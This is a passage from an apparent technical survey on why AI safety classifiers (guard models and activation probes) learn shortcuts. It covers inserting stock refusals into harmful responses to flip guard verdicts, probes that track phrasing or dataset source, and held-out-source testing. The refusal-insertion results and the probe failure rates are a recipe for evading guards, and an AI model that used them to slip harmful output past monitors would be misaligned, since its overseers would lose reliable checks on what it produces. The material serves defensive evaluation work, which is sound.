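| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
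| Qwen3Guard-8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's recall would fall from 67.4% to 29.7% if an attacker could try all three refusals on each response, and the apology quoted above would cause the same drop by itself. The two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data stayed close to their control rates, but so did the 8-billion-parameter versions of LlamaGuard3 and Qwen3Guard, which exceeded theirs by about two points.

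Smaller guards were usually easier to mislead. Feng and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger guard from each of the three families, at three insertion points and on two test sets. On average, inserted refusals flipped the smaller guard's verdict on 6 to 7.5 percentage points more responses than the larger guard's. The larger guard did worse in two of the 18 comparisons.

The effect also grew as the refusal became more complete. "I cannot" flipped 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, and "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4%. "I apologize" flipped 7.1%, and the full apology flipped 37.7%. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none. Complete control sentences flipped less than 1%, so length doesn't explain the pattern. WildGuard seems to react to the act of refusing, which is harder to filter out than a single keyword.

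Misclassifying the edited answers as refusals could explain many of WildGuard's changed harm verdicts, but few of Qwen3Guard-8B's. Both guards also label whether a response is a refusal. When WildGuard's harm verdict changed, its refusal label changed too in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B the figure was only 19%. In most cases it still classified the response as complying with the request, but labelled it harmless.

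Refusals also flipped verdicts when placed in the middle or at the end of a response. For the seven guards not trained on Aegis 2.0 data, the average flip rates on WildGuardMix's test set were 16.4% at the start, 7.7% in the middle and 12.2% at the end. On Aegis 2.0's test set they were 20.4%, 19.7% and 25.3%. The highest rate for any guard was WildGuard's 59.4%, at the end of responses from Aegis 2.0. LlamaGuard3-1B's rate there was lower, at 39.1%, but it had caught only 48.7% of the unedited responses, so refusals flipped a larger share of the responses it had caught than they did for WildGuard. Feng and colleagues ran their controls only at the start, so it isn't known how many of the flips in the middle and at the end would have happened with any other sentence.

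### Whether the training data caused the shortcut

Nothing else in the response changed, so the refusal must have caused the flips beyond the control rate. The edits don't show whether the training data made the guards sensitive to refusals, but the ranking fits that explanation. Apart from LlamaGuard3-1B, whose training data are undisclosed, the guards trained on the two audited datasets lost the most relative to their controls.

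But the guards also differ in their underlying language models, their size, their safety policies and whether they reason before answering, and these differences could affect their rates too. The two GuardReasoner models were trained on the same dataset, yet the smaller one's rate was almost six points higher. LlamaGuard3-1B's rate was nearly three times that of LlamaGuard3-8B. Only two guards were trained on Aegis 2.0 data and three on the audited datasets, which is too few to separate the effect of the data from that of the other differences.

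The choice of refusals may also have made WildGuard look worse than the others. Feng and colleagues took the three sentences from the most common refusals in WildGuardMix, so WildGuard's training data had paired these phrases with the label "unharmful" many times. The team also tried three more wordings on seven of the guards. One that began "As a helpful and respectful assistant" flipped 8.2% of Qwen3Guard-8B's verdicts, more than the original three sentences combined. It flipped 15.0% of WildGuard's verdicts, less than half the rate of the full apology. This second test left out the two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 data, so their low rates might partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

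It is also unclear why Aegis 2.0 would protect a guard. Feng and colleagues point to the varied safe responses that Gemma wrote for it. The variety might train a guard to recognise many forms of safe response, making stock refusals matter less. But these responses also add refusals labelled "safe" without adding any harmful responses that contain a refusal. The team did not count the refusals labelled "harmful" in Aegis 2.0. Kadadekar audited part of the dataset and found that stock refusals opened few of the safe responses. Relying on them would therefore help a guard little, which suggests a simpler explanation, at least for that part.

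A direct test would be to train two copies of one language model, the first on WildGuardMix and the second on the same data plus harmful responses that contain refusals. If the second copy's flip rate fell to its control rate, the lack of such examples in WildGuardMix would be the cause. Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard, but they reduced the effect in already trained guards by switching off selected internal components.

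### Probes that keep flagging after the harm is gone

Removing the harm from a text tests for the opposite error, which is flagging harmless text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used such edits to test probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes read the last-layer activations of the prompt's last token. The seven models tested came from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and had between 4 and 72 billion parameters.

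Each training set combined up to 500 prompts from one harmful dataset with up to 500 from one harmless dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back prompts from the same two datasets. The team then took probes whose harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and tested them on harmless prompts from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench.

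| Harmful training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The ranges cover the seven models. Accuracy can be near zero because HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts. A probe that called every prompt harmless would score 0% on them and 100% on Dolly, and the probes trained with ForbiddenQuestions came close to doing that. The form of the prompts could explain this, since ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench mostly contain instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would classify nearly every harmful instruction as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

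Word counts alone are enough to separate the training datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words or short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, and usually above 95%. A probe's high score on such a test therefore doesn't show whether it relies on anything beyond vocabulary.

To see what the probes respond to, the team had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The team trained probes for three of the models using four harmful datasets and two harmless ones, and tested them on the cleaned prompts. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. Other types of classifier did no better on the one model where the team tried them.

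Next, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their harmless meaning. The probes' accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of the harmful prompts. Dangerous-sounding words also matter, because the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

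The rewording experiment lacks a control. GPT-4o reworded only the harmless versions, so accuracy on them might have recovered because the probes pass anything in GPT-4o's phrasing, including a reworded request for a bomb. The recovery does show that phrasing affects the verdict, but only a test on reworded harmful prompts could show whether the probes still detect harm without the familiar phrasing.

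### How far the probe results reach

Each of Wang and colleagues' training sets had one harmful source and one harmless source, so source and label were the same variable, as with models A and B. The results show what can go wrong with such data, but not that a probe trained on many sources of each kind would fail as badly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) provides one sign that training data matter. It trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. The probes' AUCs on XSTest were between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that used only the text, so the probes had evidently found something beyond individual words. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts other authors had written by a different method, the probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's fell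 to 0.640.

The fixed threshold also makes the drop look larger. Suppose a probe gives every harmful prompt from a new dataset a score of 0.4 and every harmless one a score of 0.1. Its AUC is 1 because it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but at a threshold of 0.5 its accuracy on the harmful prompts is zero.

A study of prompt injection shows how far ranking and verdicts can diverge. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested probes on six models, using attacks on agents in simulated applications. They compared each attack with a clean twin, the same point in the same conversation without the injected text. They also replaced the injected request with a harmless notice in the same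 formatting, or with a harmless instruction to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

| Test case | Median share flagged at the default threshold |
|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% |

These figures are for probes trained in the usual way and tested on new tasks in the applications they were trained on. The probes had a median AUC of 0.87 when comparing attacks with their clean twins, so they had learned something about the injection, even though their verdicts were nearly useless. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs in the training applications, they caught a median of 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent.

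The same study shows why the usual test doesn't reveal the problem. The test's harmless examples come from other points in attacked conversations, so they differ from the attacks in position and length. A classifier that used only seven numbers describing position and length, and nothing from the model, reached AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on that test. When the attacks were compared with their clean twins instead, position no longer helped, and the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75.

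In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts on a mixture of datasets and measured AUC on the dataset they had left out. Their plain probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached about 0.81 on HarmBench, where Wang and colleagues' probes on the instruction-tuned version of that model had accuracies of 29% and 7.5%. The two results differ in both training data and metric, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. A developer who deploys a probe also has to pick a threshold, and with an AUC of 0.81, any threshold leaves many errors.

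### A failed probe and what the model represents

Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious. The models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in every dataset, including the two on which the probes had failed. The models could evidently distinguish these prompts in some way that the probes had not detected.

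A chat model receives the user's instruction followed by a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two positions in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Activations at the last token of the instruction mostly clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while those at the last fixed token mostly clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. A probe that reads the later position could therefore learn to predict refusal and miss harmful prompts when a jailbreak gets the model to comply.

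To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, the team computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and accepted prompts. They then gave the models harmless instructions, asked whether each could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations pushed the answer towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference suggests that the two directions carry different information.

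Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness direction as a classifier, defining it with 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. It correctly passed 78.5% to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused, and it caught 54.6% to 93.9% of the harmful prompts that the models had accepted. These results make it implausible that the models represent only trigger words. But the direction could still include a difference between datasets as well as harm, because this study, too, took its ordinary harmless prompts from Alpaca and its harmful ones from other datasets.

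### How controlled edits go wrong

An edit can change more than the tester intended. In the agent data that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used, a tag reading "INFORMATION" surrounds text that an attacker has planted. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guard, blocked 74% of the safe steps with this tag and 0.4% of those without it. Demirkiran and Ernstberger replaced the tag with one reading "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT" and left the enclosed text unchanged. On safe steps, this lowered the share of blocked calls by 17 percentage points, while a control that changed only spacing lowered it by 3 points.

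The effect is much smaller than the association, and for GPT-5.6 Luna there was no measurable effect despite an association of 10 points. One reason may be that steps with the tag differ from the others in ways that are relevant to risk. Another may be that the new tag conveys the same warning even more explicitly. The experiment measures sensitivity to this replacement, so it cannot show what would happen if the warning were removed.

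Demirkiran and Ernstberger also replaced the names of the agents' tools with meaningless codes, which raised the blocking rate for safe steps by 23 points. An unreadable tool name is some reason for caution, so the extra blocks are not necessarily errors. The researchers kept the tool descriptions and inputs but had no independent reviewers check whether the original labels still fit the edited steps. This check matters most for steps near the line between harmful and harmless, where a small change in meaning can change the correct label.

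Edits made by a language model can also introduce new artefacts. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose harmless words that looked or sounded like the dangerous ones, and one of their examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A probe that flags such a sentence might be reacting to its odd wording instead of its familiar structure. *RATE* (2024), which measures which attributes affect a reward model's scores, checks for this by using rewrites of rewrites. For example, a language model could remove an apology from a response and then put one back. If the classifier treats the result differently from the original, the rewriting has changed something besides the apology. The tester can then measure the apology's effect by comparing the version without an apology to the one with it restored, since the language model has rewritten both.

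A low flip rate can also hide a shortcut. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave steps with coded tool names to TS-Guard, it changed only 3 of 63 verdicts, but its risk ratings changed on 12 steps. A slightly different threshold could have turned more of those changes into flips. Comparing scores as well as verdicts would reveal such changes.

A classifier's scores won't reveal that it relies on a feature if the edited text still contains another feature that produces the same score. Suppose a classifier treats GPT-4's writing as safe because GPT-4 wrote the safe training examples. Deleting "certainly" from a response may have no effect if the classifier also recognises the paragraph structure and the closing offer of help. A tester who changed one feature at a time would see the same verdict after every edit and could wrongly conclude that none of the features matters. Changing several suspected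 features together would reveal the problem, but only if the tester had identified enough of them.

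## Testing the classifier on sources it has not seen

A held-out-source test measures a classifier's accuracy on a source that contributed no training data. Unlike a controlled edit, it does not require someone to think of a feature to test. If the classifier recognises where texts come from instead of judging their content, its accuracy should fall, whichever features it uses. But accuracy can also fall for other reasons, for example because the new source contains attacks that the training data did not cover.

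### Why a random split hides the shortcut

Developers often test classifiers by five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the examples into five equal parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Shuffling spreads each source across all five parts, so if a source has 10,000 examples, about 8,000 are in the training data and 2,000 in the test data each time. Anything that identifies the source therefore predicts the label equally well in both.

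In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much testing on unseen sources matters for probes that detect malicious prompts. The benchmark combines 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, of which 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password. For most tests, Fomin merged two password datasets, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones.

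A classifier that recognised only which dataset each prompt came from could score the prompt by that dataset's share of malicious prompts. With the dataset sizes and shares that Fomin reports, it would label about 90% of the prompts correctly in cross-validation and have an AUC of 0.97. Its AUC within any single dataset would be 0.5, because it would give every prompt there the same score. For prompts from a new dataset, it would have no known share to use as a score.

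### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin's alternative is leave-one-dataset-out testing, an established method in other areas of machine learning:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat the first three steps for every dataset.

For K datasets D₁ to D_K, the result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on everything except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy.

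The method needs K training runs. Each run takes minutes for Fomin's probes, which are logistic regressions on a model's activations. If fine-tuning a large guard 17 times costs too much, a developer could hold out a few groups of related sources instead.

AUC can't be computed for a dataset with only one label, so Fomin pools the predictions for all datasets before computing it. The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 classifiers, so it falls if one classifier gives generally higher scores than another, even when each ranks its own examples well. Cross-validation hardly has this problem, since its five classifiers are trained on nearly the same mixture of data. This mismatch in scores may explain some of the difference between the two tests' results.

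### How far the scores fell

Fomin trained probes on four language models and compared the two tests.

| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the two AUCs for the smallest model differ by 16.9. The four probes look equally good in cross-validation, but the two larger models do clearly better when the dataset is held out. A developer who used only cross-validation would therefore have had no reason to prefer them. In a partial run with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the best accuracy was 83.0%, about one point higher than with the 8-billion-parameter version.

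For six datasets, Fomin could also compare accuracy when the training data included examples from the dataset with accuracy when it did not. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
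| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them mean little. Comparing them is still more informative than reading the last column alone. Deepset was hard for the probe even when it had trained on that dataset, so the 77.7% alone would exaggerate how poorly the probe transfers.

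Averaging over datasets hides large differences between them. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, although both consist mostly of direct harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. The pooled AUC has a narrow 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915, but that interval reflects only the number of prompts. A prediction of performance on a new dataset would have a sample size of 17, the number of datasets tested.

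The threshold also transferred badly. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across individual mixed datasets. Across all the held-out predictions, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. A developer would need labelled examples from the new sources to find the better threshold.

Fomin does not say which of the datasets were written by language models. Enron contains real business emails, and employees of a software company wrote the instructions in Dolly, but language models wrote AdvBench and most of WildJailbreak. The benchmark therefore measures transfer between datasets in general, and its results don't show whether generated data widen the gap.

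Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which is a reason for caution about the paper's comparison with other companies' guards, where Fomin's probe does well on several kinds of attack. The gap between the two tests is less suspect because it counts against the probe.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for the cause, Fomin trained another version of the probe on features from a sparse autoencoder. At each token, Llama-3.1-8B's activations at a given layer are a list of 4,096 numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in representing many unrelated things. The autoencoder converts the list into 131,072 features:

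z = φ(W·h + b),

where h is the list of activations, W and b are learned weights, and φ sets most of the results to zero. On average only 47 features are active on a token. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In one jailbreak that Fomin analyses, the feature that contributed most to the verdict responds to toxic role-play.

The probe gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin's retention score measures how much of that weight remains when a dataset is missing from training:

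rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ,

where wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the feature's weight in the probe trained without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, between 1.8 and 2.1 when most datasets are left out, and 0.1 without Mosscap. Its retention is 0.05, because the minimum picks out the one dataset on which the weight depends. A negative score means that the weight changed sign.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights (28%) are shortcuts. The share depends heavily on the threshold, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7. For Gemma-3-27B, the share at 0.5 is 44%.

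Six of the 14 features are at least 1.5 times as active on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would look like good indicators of malice in an ordinary audit. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

Low retention means that a feature's weight depends on one dataset, but the feature may still be relevant to harm. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 features and supplies nearly all of the benchmark's attempts to extract a password. A feature that correctly detected these attempts would lose most of its weight without Mosscap. A feature that responded to the system prompt, which is identical in every Mosscap example, would too, so the retention score can't be used to distinguish them.

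Removing the 14 features hardly changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866, with gains on some datasets and losses on others. Fomin suggests that the remaining features carry much of the same information, so the paper does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Why the cause of the gap remains open

A classifier has the information it needs to learn a source shortcut. One trained on the autoencoder's features identified the correct dataset out of 18 for 96.6% of the prompts, and one trained on the raw activations did so for 89.1%. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. But the datasets also differ in subject and format, so a classifier can easily tell Enron's emails from password attacks without using any subtle trace of who wrote them.

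Fomin also found that the probe's weights overlap with the directions in activation space that best identify the dataset. The top 16 such directions account for 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. This overlap could mean that the probe uses the source to predict the label, but a probe that detects harm correctly could also produce it. Most of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so detecting harm helps to identify the dataset.

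The accuracy drop on Jayavibhav is hard to explain by source recognition alone. Accuracy fell by 25 points when the dataset was left out of training, yet half of its prompts are malicious, so a prompt's source gives no clue to its label. The probe must have learned something that separates the two classes within this dataset but does not carry over. That could be a difference in wording between its malicious and harmless prompts, or a definition of "malicious" that the other datasets don't share.

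New kinds of attack could also explain part of the gap. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, leaving no dataset of direct harmful requests in training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on either one had apparently helped the probe recognise the other.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives an idea of how much coverage matters when the same model writes the training and test data. Four language models each wrote training conversations for three probes, one detecting high-stakes situations, one detecting replies that could injure someone, and one detecting replies that follow the user's instruction. Each model wrote examples for both labels and for several kinds of conversation. To measure transfer, Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and tested it on the other kinds in the same generated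 set, then repeated this with examples from existing datasets.

| Probe detects | AUC on other kinds, generated | AUC on other kinds, existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

In the middle column, the same generator wrote both classes, so the writer's identity cannot predict the label. The AUC for harmful replies is still only 0.86, so a classifier can do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of conversation even when it cannot use the writer as a shortcut. In the last column, most kinds of conversation also come from different datasets, which may be one reason the figures are lower.

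Neither study completely separates these causes. Fomin measured a gap, but it is not known whether the gap comes from shortcuts, missing kinds of attack, inconsistent labels or the pooling of scores. About 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, have exact copies in another dataset. The probe had therefore already seen some of the prompts in its "new" datasets, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. None of the seven standard fixes Fomin tried closed the gap.

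### Generated data that did transfer

Other studies found that classifiers trained on generated data work well on sources they have not seen. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested their bioweapons classifiers on two sets of harmful prompts. The first has about 4,000 prompts, which the team made by applying transformations such as ciphers and jailbreak templates to a fixed set of dangerous biology questions. Only some of these transformations were in the training data. The second has 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, whom Anthropic had asked to attack its models.

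On this test, a classifier made by retraining only the last layer of the guarded model did about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the guarded model's compute to run. The best probes matched separate classifiers that use between 2% and 9% of the guarded model's compute. The scores combine all the harmful prompts, so they don't show how much worse the classifiers did on the unseen transformations.

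The team also compared each classifier's test score with its loss on generated data similar to its training data. The classifiers with few retrained layers had much higher losses than fully trained ones with similar test scores. Their losses were close to those of much smaller models that scored far worse on the test. Choosing a classifier by this loss would therefore have favoured the wrong ones.

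The red-team prompts are weaker evidence than they seem. The team kept only prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from the model, and another classifier decided which answers were harmful. If that classifier missed an attack, the attack never reached the test. The test therefore could not reveal any blind spot that it shared with the new classifiers, and shared blind spots are plausible because the classifiers learned from similar generated data. The red-teamers also did not know about the new classifiers, so they could not adapt to them.

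In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) used 2,000 generated records of AI agents at work to choose prompts for LLM monitors that look for covert sabotage. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 records from working software environments. The monitors scored up to 0.866 on a version of AUC limited to low false-positive rates, on which guessing scores 0.1. Most tuning beyond choosing among 15 prompts and three models brought no gain or lowered the test score. However, a monitor tuned on 1,000 records from the test environments did no better, scoring 0.81.

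*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a personal-data detector that Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, built for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. The detector finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agent. To avoid training on customers' personal data, the team trained the detector only on generated text, then tested it on real messages in English and Japanese. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features, which Rakuten deployed, kept much more of their recall on the real messages than probes on raw activations did. A small fine-tuned language model did as well as the deployed probes or better, depending on how strictly the team counted a match.

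A source shortcut is less likely in Rakuten's task than in most safety datasets. The detector labels each token, and one message contains both personal data and ordinary words. The writer's style is the same for both, so the detector cannot use it to tell which tokens are personal. The detector could still learn a different shortcut, for instance if the generating model invents phone numbers in only a few formats.

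The success of the autoencoder features may not generalize either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that such features did not generally improve probes, even where a probe on raw activations might learn a spurious correlation. In Fomin's held-out tests, the features made the probe worse on Llama-3.1-8B and better on Gemma-3-27B.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on prompts that GPT-4o had written and tested them on six other datasets, five of them natural text. The average AUC was above 0.91. Fomin reports practically the same figure, 0.912, as evidence of poor generalisation, although that figure is pooled rather than averaged over datasets. The two differ in tone mainly because Fomin compares the result with 0.996 in cross-validation, while McKenzie and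 colleagues compare theirs with language models that need much more compute and did about as well.

Whether an AUC of 0.91 is good enough depends on the use. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes prompts, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. They recommend using the probe as a first filter that passes suspicious prompts to a stronger classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers for cyber misuse, concludes that distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and LLM classifiers.

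In the studies by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues and by McKenzie and colleagues, the same model or model family wrote the examples for both classes. Most of Fomin's datasets contain only one class. This is consistent with a link between source and label making transfer worse, but the studies also differ in what they detect, which models they probe and how they measure success. A fair comparison would train two classifiers using the same generators, topics and number of examples. Each generator would write both classes for one classifier and only one class for the other. The comparison would then test both classifiers on a generator absent from both training sets.

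### What to hold out from generated data

A developer with generated data can hold out examples by any column of the provenance table. The most useful columns are the generating model, the prompt template and the labelling model.

To hold out a generator, the developer needs at least two generators for each class. If model A wrote every harmful example, holding out A removes all the harmful training data. The held-out generator should also have written texts in both classes, so that the developer can measure the classifier's errors on harmful and harmless texts separately. Related models, including a model trained on another's output, count as one generator because the classifier may recognise their shared style. Fomin notes that the test understates the problem when datasets share a method of construction.

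Varying the generator and the topic separately also helps. For example, four generators could each write harmful and harmless requests on the same ten topics.

| Training data | Test data | A drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Three generators, ten topics | Fourth generator, same topics | Reliance on the generators' writing |
| Four generators, nine topics | Same generators, tenth topic | Missing coverage |

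To measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when the fourth generator is left out of its training data, the developer can train a second classifier on all four generators, using the same total number of examples, and test both on the same texts from the fourth generator that neither has seen. The difference in their accuracy is the loss. Comparing the first classifier's accuracy on the fourth generator with its accuracy on the first three is not enough, because some sources are harder to classify than others.

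To hold out a template, the developer must remove everything derived from it from the training data. If a pipeline translates one request into five languages and disguises it with three jailbreak templates, a random split can put the original in the training set and a translation in the test set. The developer should keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split. To test whether the classifier relies on a particular disguise, the developer can leave that disguise out of the training data, as Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did.

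If the same model labels the training and test data, a classifier can score higher by copying that model's mistakes, even when every test text is new. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the training prompts and to label both the training and the test data. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" instead of a broader one, though people who checked a sample largely agreed with its labels. Labelling the test data with a different language model would reduce this risk but not remove it, because models can share biases. Most of the judge models in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, for example, favoured apologies.

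Held-out sources remain informative only if the developer doesn't use them to make decisions about the classifier. Someone who tries 50 versions of a classifier and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out generator has fitted the classifier to that generator. Choosing the threshold on that generator's data has the same effect. A simple precaution is to use one held-out source for these choices and another for the final test.

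None of these tests includes inputs from the people who will use the system. To test on those, the developer needs a sample of real traffic labeled by human reviewers. Even a small sample can help in training, though examples used for training can't also be used for testing. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes improved noticeably when they added 32 examples from the target dataset.

A random sample of traffic gives a good estimate of a classifier's false-positive rate, but it contains too few harmful messages to estimate recall well. Suppose one message in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers label 10,000 messages. About 9,990 are harmless, and if the classifier flags 50 of these, its false-positive rate is 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 0.7%. Only about ten messages are harmful. If the classifier catches eight of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence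 interval from 44% to 97%.

Reviewing only flagged messages would find more harmful examples, but none that the classifier missed. Reviewing messages that the classifier passed is slow. If reviewers find nothing harmful among 3,000 of them, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful, which is no lower than the rate assumed for all traffic. To measure recall, the developer therefore also needs attacks written by people, with human reviewers deciding which are harmful.

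## Repairing the examples and the labels

A developer who finds that a classifier relies on a shortcut can change the data and retrain the classifier. If the suspected feature is in the texts, the developer needs examples in which it no longer predicts the label. If the labels are wrong, the developer has to correct them or the model that assigns them.

### The crossed design

In a crossed design, every generator, template and style produces both harmful and harmless examples. In the earlier example, model A wrote all the harmful texts and model B all the harmless ones. In a crossed dataset of 10,000 texts, each model writes half of each class:

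| | Written by A | Written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Harmless | 2,500 | 2,500 |

Half of A's texts and half of B's are now harmful, so the writer no longer predicts the label. Four rules for flagging a text scored 100% on the original dataset, but only "it is harmful" still does on the crossed one. The rule "A wrote it" scores 50%, and the two rules that combine harm with the writer score 75%.

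Having each model write both harmful and harmless examples is not enough if other features still differ between the classes. GPT-4 wrote both harmful and harmless direct requests for WildGuardMix, yet the harmless prompts tend to be questions and the harmful ones commands. The developer therefore also has to balance sentence form and template across the classes, including combinations of these features, because two features that are each balanced can still predict the label together. One way is to use the same template for both classes and change only the part that describes the harm.

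Crossing four generators, five templates, two sentence forms and two labels gives 80 cells. A dataset of 60,000 examples would have 750 in each, so the dataset doesn't have to grow, but someone has to check every cell for refusals and off-topic texts. Crossing also removes some useful clues. If most real attacks on a system are commands, a guard trained on crossed data can't use that pattern, so it may be less accurate on average but better at catching attacks phrased as questions.

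### When a model will not write one cell

A safety-trained model, A, may refuse to write its share of the harmful texts. If it produces only 200 usable ones, the developer can keep 200 of its harmless texts and have another model, B, write 4,800 of each kind. A's style then doesn't predict the label, although its 200 harmful texts are probably mild because it agreed to write them. If A writes no harmful texts, the developer should not use it for harmless ones either. The dataset then lacks harmless text in A's style, which the classifier may often encounter in use because most deployed chatbots are safety-trained.

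A developer with access to a helpful-only version of model A can use it to write the examples for both classes. Having one model paraphrase all the texts works less well, because a classifier can often still recognise the original writer.

A developer can fill some empty cells without a generator. WildGuardMix has no harmful response labelled as a refusal, but a script can insert a refusal into a harmful answer, as Feng and colleagues did to test guards. The developer could add such texts to the training data and keep other refusal wordings for testing.

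### Counterfactual augmentation

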